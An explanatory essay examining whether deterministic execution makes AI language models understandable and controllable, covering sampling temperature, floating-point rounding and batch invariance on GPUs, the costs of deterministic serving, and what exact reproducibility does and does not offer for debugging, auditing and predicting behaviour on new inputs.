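# Does deterministic execution make an AI system understandable and controllable?

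## What determinism, understanding and control mean

A deterministic system always gives the same output when it has the same input, starting state and configuration. Pocket calculators and most ordinary software are deterministic. Chatbots and other AI systems that generate text usually are not, as companies run them, so a person who types the same question twice may get two different answers. This variation is easy to notice and unwelcome in many settings, so engineers, vendors and consultants value determinism in AI. Some go further and treat determinism as what makes a system transparent and keeps it under human control.

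The definition of determinism, however, does not mention people. Concluding that people can understand and control a deterministic system takes several steps: a deterministic system is repeatable, a repeatable system is predictable, a predictable system is understandable, and an understandable system is controllable. People who rely on this argument tend to start from determinism or repeatability and go straight to understanding or control, skipping the steps in between.

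### Who relies on the chain

The vendor Literal Labs gives one of the fullest statements of the view that determinism brings understanding and control in *Deterministic AI*, a page promoting its Logic-Based Networks. The company makes three promises under the heading "Repeatable. Traceable. Controllable." Repeatable means that the same input and model state give an identical result. Traceable means that engineers can inspect, test and validate the path from input to output because, the company says, that path is stable. Controllable means that people can govern the system through rules, constraints and thresholds, and that its behaviour does not drift between configuration changes.

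Literal Labs also concedes that a deterministic model "can still be opaque", since a neural network with fixed internal numbers will always repeat its answer but may provide no explanation for it. The company considers repeatability necessary but not sufficient for explanation, and says the logical structure of its own product has to supply the rest. The careful version of its argument therefore does not rest on determinism alone, although the heading suggests that it does.

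*Looking inside the LLM* (2025), by the consultancy Deloitte, lists four technical barriers to understanding large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One is chance. Identical inputs can yield different outputs, "unlike deterministic systems", so researchers have to study statistical patterns instead of clear causes. This implies that a deterministic system shows its causes clearly. But the other three barriers (several features sharing the same parameters, knowledge spread across the whole network, and goals pursued without a traceable line of reasoning) would remain even if the model gave identical answers every time.

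A milder form appears in advice on deploying these models. *Deterministic AI Guardrails* (Toback, 2026), a post on a Duke University site, describes the common practice of surrounding a language model with rule-based checks, which "do exactly what they're told", so that reliable systems constrain less predictable ones. Toback thinks the practice is sound but the vocabulary is a rebranding. That is probably fair for a filter with a few dozen rules. But a program with a bug also does exactly what its code tells it every time, which may not be what its programmers wanted.

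In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticised how people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. The argument from determinism is similar, but it starts from being able to repeat a system's behaviour rather than being able to see the system.

### The links, one at a time

A system is repeatable when running it again in practice gives the same output. Repeatability requires more than theoretical determinism, because someone has to keep everything that affects the output the same, including parts of the hardware and software that users never see.

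An AI system is predictable when someone can say what it will do on a new input without running it. If its runs are exactly repeatable, a complete record of them shows what it will do when given the same inputs again. The record helps predict its output on a new input only if someone has found a pattern that carries over.

A system is understandable when a person can explain why it behaves as it does, well enough to predict its behaviour on new cases and find its faults. A person can also make predictions without such an explanation, as when a sailor uses a tide table to predict high water without knowing anything about the moon's gravity.

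A system is controllable if people can get the behaviour they want from it, correct that behaviour and stop it, without unintended effects. Control theory also has a narrower, mathematical definition of controllability. Understanding a system does not guarantee control over it. For example, astronomers can fully explain solar eclipses but cannot change when they happen.

Each "therefore" is thus a separate claim, and each could hold for some systems and fail for others.

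### Where chance enters a language model

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a transformed total. During training, software adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In an ordinary deployed network, the weights then stay fixed until its makers release a new version.

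A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are units of text, often words or pieces of words. They average about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. To write a sentence, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

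The textbook slides in Stanford University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* split this step in two. First the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. Then the software turns the scores into probabilities and chooses. A setting called temperature, written T, fixes how much chance enters the choice. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

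where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2.0 and 1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the first token has probability 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and the second has 0.27. At T = 0.5 the division doubles the scores to 4.0 and 2.0, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. Raising the temperature to 2 brings the probabilities closer together, at 0.62 and 0.38. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, so programmers define that case separately as greedy decoding, in which the software takes the token with the larger score. This definition fits the formula, since the probability of the top token approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

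Cohere's *Temperature*, a guide for the model provider's customers, says without qualification that temperature 0 "will always yield the same output". *temperature*, from the programming site Real Python, warns that outputs can still vary in practice. Users also can't always choose the setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, Anthropic stopped supporting it with Claude Opus 4.7.

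In the sense used here, a process can be deterministic without being predictable. Greedy decoding is deterministic because it always picks the token with the highest score, which leaves nothing to chance. But when the question is unfamiliar and the answer is long, usually nobody can tell beforehand which tokens those will be. The Stanford slides describe greedy decoding as "so predictable that it is deterministic", as if the two words meant different degrees of the same quality.

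Sampling can be deterministic. Computers commonly draw "random" numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same series. If everything else stays equal, a language model at T = 1 with a fixed seed will repeat its answer token for token, even if the answer looks arbitrary. Microsoft's interface offers a seed setting, but the company promises only a best effort to reproduce answers. Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that engineers can make even systems that need randomness fully reproducible, and he blames poor engineering when they fail to.

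Temperature and seed both take effect after the network has computed its scores. If the network scores one token 2.0 and another 1.0 for a given text, it gives them the same scores at every temperature. Someone who wants to know why the first token scored higher has to analyze the same weights, perhaps hundreds of billions of them, whether the system uses greedy decoding or sampling.

### What there is to understand

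Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three senses in which a model can be "transparent". The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation, as when a branching point in a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

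None of this depends on whether the finished model always gives the same output for the same input. Simulatability depends mostly on size, so Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree, which many people consider inherently transparent, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy and weak immune systems. A reader could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the weight, even though it is a single fixed number with a plain label.

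Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divided the subject differently, by what a person knows about a program.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because programmers have patched them over the years with local fixes that make the code work but have no principled basis.

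Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation with two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had not noticed.

Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run of a program, on particular hardware with particular data. For example, when a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescope's electronics and corrupt the data. Nobody will find that fault by reading the algorithm or the code.

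Exact repetition is most directly relevant to the last of these. If a flipped bit has spoiled a calculation, a second run on the original data will give a different result and expose the problem. But Creel argued that a person can have any one form of transparency without the others, and neural networks are a clear example. Given the input and the weights, someone could calculate the response of every unit in a smaller network, layer by layer, and so work out how it would classify a new image. That person would still not know why the network classifies images successfully, or how much each unit contributed.

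Creel had a related objection to Lipton's simulatability. Tracing one input to its output may show only that this path was easy, as when a program receives a bad input and immediately stops with an error message. To understand the whole system, a person needs to know how its parts work together across inputs, including inputs nobody has tried. The inference from repeatable to understandable is weakest here, because repetition lets an engineer trace the same path as often as necessary but doesn't explain the other paths.

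### Size, design and outcomes

If chance is not what makes neural networks hard to understand, something else must be. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines five candidates from the literature: the number of parameters, continuous values, nonlinearity, internal variables with no defined meaning, and training in small steps on random batches of data. It considers two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives output y for input x, and training-opaque when they cannot tell how its training data produced its parameters.

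Søgaard took small models that experts consider transparent, added one property at a time, and asked whether the model became opaque. For example, a simple classifier might weigh each word of a film review separately. If the review is short, a person can explain the verdict by saying that these eight words outweigh those four. With millions of relevant parameters, nobody can explain it this way because nobody can hold all the factors in mind. Size alone is therefore enough to cause inference-opacity. Nonlinearity is not enough, since small decision trees are nonlinear and still easy to read, and Søgaard ruled out continuity and undefined internal variables on similar grounds. Step-by-step training causes training-opacity when the result depends on the order of the data and nobody has kept a record of that order.

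The test can also be applied to chance at the moment of output, which is not among the five. If a coin toss replaces one of the verdicts in a small decision tree for loan applications, a reader can still tell which applicants will be decided by the toss and how often each result will occur. The tree becomes less predictable in single cases but no more opaque. Removing chance from the output of a very large network does not reduce the network's size. Chance also sets the order of the batches in training, and a complete record would make that history accessible, though the record would be enormous.

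Søgaard's claim that size is the only source of inference-opacity, so that no small model is opaque in this way, is a bold hypothesis, not a proven result. The test also depends on researchers' existing agreement about what counts as transparent, so it is only as reliable as that agreement. The positive result looks safer. Every computation inside a network is explicit, and someone could in principle print them all, but the complete and exact printout would be too long for anyone to use.

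Kroll would regard this line of inquiry as too mechanical. On this view, no software is wholly inscrutable, because people can always understand it in two other ways. One is through its design: what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected, and why they judged it fit for the purpose. The other is through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. For example, the news organisation ProPublica reviewed COMPAS, a risk score that supports bail decisions in the United States. Without having to trace the score's internal arithmetic, ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. If a system still stays opaque, Kroll attributes this to the choices and power of those who run it.

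Kroll and Søgaard disagree less than they seem to, because Søgaard was asking about the calculation and Kroll about the tool in its setting. Kroll granted that learned systems are generally difficult to understand as mechanisms, and that audits cannot be sure of uncovering a mechanism. How well Kroll's approach works depends on how clearly the tool's purpose is defined. A bail score has one output and a stated use, so its designers can say what counts as a fault and auditors can look for it. A general chatbot accepts any text, its design documents constrain its behaviour only loosely, and no set of tests covers much of what people will type.

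Kroll also gives the best argument for the early part of the chain, which is that reproducibility generally helps transparency because an investigator who can reconstruct what a system did has something definite to examine. But a system does not have to be deterministic for people to study its design or measure its outcomes, and they have long done both with games of chance. The spreadsheet and the die described below show that determinism and understanding do not always go together.

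| | People understand it | People do not understand it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | A pocket calculator adding two numbers | An office spreadsheet with thousands of linked formulas, whose author left years ago |
| Random | A fair die: nobody can call the next throw, but each face comes up about one time in six | A chatbot that samples its answers |

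## How repeatable a neural network is at temperature zero

Most hosted models don't always give the same text for the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, which removes chance from the choice of tokens. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the variation to how computers round when they add numbers. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which depends on how busy the server is. Occasionally, differences in rounding change which of two tokens gets the higher score.

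### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. In a format with three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, has to be rounded. The grouping of a sum can therefore change its result. A computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to so large a number. It gives 0.1 for 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20), because the two large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers that sum to zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

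Language models commonly run in BF16, a much coarser format that stores each number in 16 bits and uses only 7 of them for the digits after the first. FP16, another 16-bit format, uses 10 bits for those digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 uses 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which both 16-bit formats store as exactly 1. A model computes a token's score through a very long series of sums, and this kind of loss happens repeatedly along the way.

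### How other people's requests change the order

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. To keep the cores busy, a server handles several users' requests together as a batch. The programs that carry out each operation on the chip, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on the batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request on a chip with two cores. If the request is alone, the kernel gives each core half of the sum and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each core has enough work to take whole requests, and the kernel adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The rounding may differ between the two cases even though the numbers are the same.

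The server as a whole can still be deterministic, returning exactly the same answers if it receives exactly the same set of requests again. But each user supplies only one of those requests and can't see the others, so part of the configuration in the definition of determinism changes from run to run without the user knowing. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the content of the other requests never affected the results, but their number sometimes did. Batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading in a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens.

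Many GPU cores work at once during the forward pass, the calculation that leads from the text to the scores, but the chip normally combines their results in a set order. Each core sums its own share, and a further step adds the shares together. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU can multiply the same two large matrices 1,000 times this way and get the same answer to the last bit. A popular explanation for varying outputs is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. An operation called the atomic add does work like that, and a kernel that uses it can give different results on identical inputs, but the forward pass normally contains no atomic adds.

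Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the mistaken account by quoting the paper by Yuan and colleagues. Their measurements don't depend on that account, since they deliberately varied the batch size and hardware and recorded the results.

Thinking Machines Lab's statement that every kernel in the forward pass is deterministic is too broad. Cankaya found that some kernels for models with heavily compressed weights use atomic adds, and that Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one such kernel and constant results with another. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a worse case on NVIDIA's GH200 chip, where an immediate rerun of the same calculation matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions in the text. The cause was an attention routine in one of NVIDIA's libraries. A software setting meant to enforce determinism did not help, but switching off the routine raised the match to 100%. Changing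 batch sizes are still the better explanation for the variation that users of hosted models usually see.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences never reach the text, because the leading token is usually far ahead. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition for a change. Let v1 be the token with the highest score z(v1) in one run, and let Δz(v) be the amount by which token v's score differs in another run. Leaving exact ties aside, the other run picks a different token if and only if, for some token v,

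Δz(v) - Δz(v1) > z(v1) - z(v)

Rounding changes which token the model picks only if another token's score gains more on the top score than it was behind. Suppose the top token scores 12.00 and another scores 11.98. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.02, the second gains 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 gap, so the model picks the second token. If the second token had scored 9.00, the same errors would not change the model's choice.

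Yuan and colleagues recorded one of these near-ties. In one run the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". In another run, with the same question and the same text up to that point, it gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. Across 2.6 million positions, the top token typically led by a wide margin, but at about 1% of positions it was at most a tenth more probable than the runner-up. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer has around ten positions where the choice of token could change.

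Once a token flips, every later token depends on the new one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to the same requests, first running them one at a time and then under a realistic load. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs either never matched again or differed again almost immediately.

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and asked for 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with kernels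 whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same.

### How much the differences matter

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. Yuan and colleagues tested whether such changes can also affect whether a model's answer is correct. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems.

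| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, so there are many more points where a token can change. The first model's answers to a given problem also varied in length across configurations, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

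The 9-point spread amounts to fewer than three problems, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a newer, larger test. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 1,319 school-level mathematics problems at three levels of server load, running on SGLang, a common open-source program for serving language models, with its standard settings. Changing the load alone altered the text of 790 answers but the final result of just 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. This stable average does little to help someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular wrong answer.

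### What a fixed seed adds

At temperature zero, a seed has no effect because there are no random draws to fix. With sampling switched on, a seed fixes the draws but not the token probabilities. In the earlier example with two candidate tokens, the first had a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, or 0.73106 to five places. If the software chooses the first token whenever the draw is below that figure, a draw of 0.73105 selects it. If a different batch size lowers the probability to 0.73104, the same draw selects the other token.

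Sometimes setting the seed doesn't fix the random numbers used for sampling. Serving software may assign them by position in the batch, so a request that changes position receives different ones. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by tying the state of the random number generator to the request. SGLang has a sampling function that computes its random numbers directly from the seed, but Xin and colleagues found that seeded output could still change in SGLang's deterministic mode. It changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

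Their own system reproduced 512 seeded answers bit for bit at temperature 1, even when they ran in different batches. A model that samples its tokens can therefore be more repeatable than one that never does, if engineers have made the arithmetic reproducible only for the first.

Researchers often average over many sampled answers instead of trying to repeat one. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging doesn't always remove the effect of rounding. On MATH500, the average accuracy of the first model in the table varied by 0.32 points across configurations in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. But on AIME'24, with 64 samples per problem, it varied more in FP32 (0.74) than in BF16 (0.37). They attribute this to the small number of problems, which is plausible but also means that the case against BF16 is weaker for averaged sampling than for greedy decoding.

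### How batch-invariant kernels fix the order

A system has batch invariance if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so the rounding errors are the same every time, though the arithmetic is no more exact.

Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three kinds of operation in the forward pass that involve long sums. For normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, the kernel always computes each request's whole sum on one core, even when the batch is so small that other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled a single way of dividing the work and used it for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

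Attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the tokens before it, was harder. When the text is long, the kernel has to split the sum because one core would take too long to compute it. Ordinary kernels divide the text evenly into as many pieces as they need to keep the chip busy. A text of 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 at one time and two of 500 at another, which changes how the additions are grouped. The lab instead kept the size of the pieces constant. With a size of 256, the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

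A separate speed test used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman experiment. A server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard kernels, 55 seconds with the lab's first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a version that had a better attention kernel.

### What repeatability costs

Both SGLang and vLLM, the other widely used open-source serving program, have since added a deterministic mode. According to vLLM's documentation page *batch invariance*, its mode works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, but operators have to switch it on. They have a good reason to leave it off, because deterministic mode is slower. Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% loss in SGLang's throughput, the amount of text it produces per second, when a large set of requests was waiting. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% in vLLM.

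Deterministic execution can also slow responses for people who didn't ask for repeatability. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server with 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415.

An alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens at full speed and checks them afterwards. It recomputes the tokens in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected text. The system checks only requests that need determinism. In the test with 11 requests, it generated 911 tokens per second.

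Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to 256 places with dummy entries while generating the answers. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. This works well for large jobs that keep most of the places full, but for a single user on an otherwise idle server, nearly all of the computation would go into the dummy entries.

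The cheapest general solution so far is probably Detent. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The variation comes from the serving program, which looks at the batch and picks a different kernel, or different settings for it. Detent fixes the few values on which that choice depends, six for one of the main test models and nine for the other. Each token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, whereas the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. (The most extreme ratios came from servers that were falling further and further behind.)

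A developer that writes its own kernels may be able to avoid the trade-off. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole system, including two attention kernels that handle different loads but add numbers in the same order. DeepSeek calls the overhead this adds when generating answers negligible. The overhead of repeatability in 2025 was therefore due at least as much to immature software as to hardware limits.

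### Other chips and number formats

All of these guarantees hold only within one installation. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes another deterministic serving system, explicitly treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment and does not guarantee identical outputs across them.

Neural networks often don't repeat their outputs at temperature zero. Cooper and colleagues ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100, with greedy decoding in BF16. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems. On a single chip, changing the make-up of the batches altered 6% to 25% of outputs in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and none in the other two.

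Some of the variation first seen between chips came from the prompt template, not from arithmetic. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the instructions before the user's prompt, so test runs that continued past midnight gave the model a different input. Up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between chips for that reason alone.

More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of near-ties shrinks in proportion to the gap, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many flips, but no level of precision eliminates them. With LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32, up to 0.5% of problems still produced different text on different chips. Cooper and colleagues instead wrote kernels for the network's matrix multiplications that add in the same order on every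 chip and avoid the specialised circuits whose rounding varies between generations. Only one problem in all their tests still diverged, because an attention kernel they had not replaced produced an exact tie on the H100.

Changing the number format has a similar effect on a single chip. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 and found that repeated runs in the same format gave identical text, but 49% to 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats. One 3-billion-parameter model solved 9 out of 100 mathematics problems only in BF16 and another 10 only in FP16, yet its total scores were almost the same, at 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16. Du and colleagues reduced the disagreement by recalculating the final token scores in FP32 wherever the top two were very close. On a small model, this raised exact agreement from 41% to 63% and took less than 4% more time, but the benefit disappeared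 at a batch size of eight.

Users of a hosted model generally can't find out which chip or number format served them, and the provider may change either. For someone who knows these details, the behaviour is very orderly. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got identical results from different cards of the same GPU model after fixing the software versions, the number format and its kernels, the way the GPUs shared the work, and the batch size. He then wrote a program that imitates four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, using a 4-gigabyte table of how the hardware rounds one function. It reproduced the chips' calculations for a 4-billion-parameter model bit for bit, including the rounding errors.

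## What exact repetition helps with and what it hides

Making a neural network exactly repeatable usually slows it down somewhat, but it lets engineers reproduce a failure, trace it to a particular change and check later what the system did. These benefits apply only to inputs that someone has already run.

### Replaying and tracing failures

Some bugs in ordinary software depend on timing. Two threads, parts of a program that run side by side, may write to the same memory in an unlucky order, and the fault can disappear when a programmer looks for it. Mozilla engineers built the debugging tool rr to catch such bugs in the Firefox browser. It records one run of a program by saving all its outside input, such as file contents, network data and the time, and the points at which the processor switched between threads. The program's own code determines the rest, so rr can replay the run with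 the same values in memory at every step. A programmer can then stop at the crash and step backwards to the instruction that wrote the bad value. The program doesn't have to be deterministic, because the recording supplies whatever would otherwise vary.

Engineers can treat a language model the same way. They need the weights, the model's complete input text, the temperature and seed, the software versions, the number format, the type of chip and, unless the kernels are batch-invariant, the batch size. They don't need all of this for every question. If the log contains the model's answer, an engineer can feed that text back through the network and see, to within rounding, how probable each token was, even if the software chose it at random.

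Exact repetition also helps developers find which change caused a failure. Suppose a system fails on a prompt that it handled properly a month ago, and its developers have made 1,000 changes since. They can test the version halfway through those changes, work out which half contains the change that caused the failure, and repeat the process on that half. About ten tests are enough, since 2^10 is 1,024. But one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, so a faulty version has to fail every time it is tested.

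Developers catch such failures early with regression tests, which run a fixed set of inputs after every change. If execution is repeatable, the test can compare each output with a stored copy, and any difference must come from the change. This works well for changes that should not affect the output, such as a cleanup of the server code. New weights will alter much of the text even when the answers are just as good, so tests of a new model have to check some property of the answer, such as whether a program it wrote runs.

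### Checking what a system did

If a bank uses a model to assess loans and an applicant disputes a refusal six months later, an auditor can rerun the case. A matching output supports the bank's account of which model and data it used, though it doesn't make the refusal fair. The auditor also needs assurance that nobody has edited the record. The bank can provide this by giving an outsider, at the time of the decision, a cryptographic hash of the record, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the record changes. The bank should also have to commit to the seed before running the model. Otherwise it could try seeds until it got the answer it wanted and log only that run, and the rerun would still match.

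A similar check can reveal whether a provider ran the model it claims to have run. Smaller or more heavily compressed models are cheaper to serve, so a provider has a motive to substitute one. An auditor with a copy of the promised weights can rerun a random sample of requests and compare the results. If honest runs always match bit for bit, even one mismatch needs an explanation. If honest runs can differ slightly, the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest provider may be able to use a slightly altered model without being caught.

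Each use requires something beyond the basic record of weights, prompt, settings, seed, software and hardware:

| Purpose | What to store as well |
| --- | --- |
| Replaying a failure | Anything that reached the system during the run, such as search results and the time |
| Finding the change responsible | Every version of the weights, code and configuration since the last good run |
| Regression testing | The expected output, or a check that any good output will pass |
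| Checking a logged decision | The output, and a hash of the whole record in an outsider's hands |
| Checking a provider's model | The output, and a copy of the promised weights under the auditor's control |

### An experiment in training

Exact agreement can also matter during training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers usually run the model in one program, the sampler, to write answers quickly, and in another, the trainer, to calculate the adjustments. Both use the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This slightly violates the simplest training methods' assumption that the answers came from exactly the model being adjusted.

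Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems in three ways. In the first run, the lab ignored the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities. The reward, the score the answers earned, collapsed partway through, and around step 318 the training loss and the mismatch both jumped.

In the second run, the lab applied a standard correction called importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's influence by the trainer's probability for it divided by the sampler's. If the sampler gave an answer a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gave it 0.40, the answer counts 0.8 times as much. Training went smoothly, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the sampler's and trainer's probabilities differ, stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. In the third run, the lab made the sampler and trainer match bit for bit. The divergence was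 zero throughout, and training was smooth without any correction.

A very small numerical mismatch can ruin a training run, and exact agreement is one way to prevent that. The correction also worked, so exact agreement wasn't essential here, and one run of each kind is too few to tell which remedy is better. The model still sampled its answers, so the benefit didn't come from removing chance.

### Identical answers and correct answers

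A system that repeats itself exactly also repeats its mistakes. If a model running at temperature zero gives the wrong date for a battle, a second run will give the same wrong date, and a user who takes the agreement as confirmation will trust the date more for no good reason.

The reverse also happens. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked models many times at temperature zero to write a priority queue, a data structure that returns the most urgent item first. Mistral Medium wrote 50 different Python programs in 50 runs, and all of them passed their tests. That is fairly weak evidence of correctness, because the model also wrote the tests.

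A stricter experiment used Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many faulty programs before they can run, and supplied 28 tests in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six different programs in ten runs. All six compiled, kept all 28 tests and passed them, and they differed only in things like variable names, comments and code arrangement. Claude 3 Haiku had been much more consistent than Opus 4.6 on the Python task, with 94% of its outputs identical, but it failed to produce valid Rust.

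Jacopin calls nondeterminism "orthogonal to quality", which fits Opus 4.6 but not Mistral Medium in Rust. Mistral's 50 Rust programs were also all different, and only 31 compiled. A developer who ran the model once would probably have seen a working program and not known that 19 of the 50 runs had failed.

New versions can change behaviour too. Claude 3 Haiku and Haiku 4.5 kept the tests supplied in the Python prompts, but the version between them, 3.5, removed every test. Jacopin therefore advises developers to use a fixed model version, test again whenever they update it, and run each test several times even at temperature zero.

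### Inputs nobody has tried

Repetition gives no direct information about new inputs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an agent's behaviour in familiar conditions determines its behaviour in new ones. They generously assumed that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, always prefers the decision that this model rates best, and knows the true effects of its decisions in the familiar setting. They also assumed that the observer has unlimited data from that setting.

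In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types, which the observer can't see. An outcome of 1 is good and 0 is bad. The observer wants to know what the system will do if every patient also takes a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Two internal models fit the existing data equally well, but their predictions for the new situation differ:

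| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure already? | Outcome now (A, B) | With the drug, model 1 (A, B) | With the drug, model 2 (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | No | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

With either model, the system chooses treatment B today. Once patients take the second drug, it still chooses B with model 1 but switches to A with model 2. The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with healthy blood pressure. An observer could replay today's cases a million times, get bit-identical results, and still not know which model the system uses.

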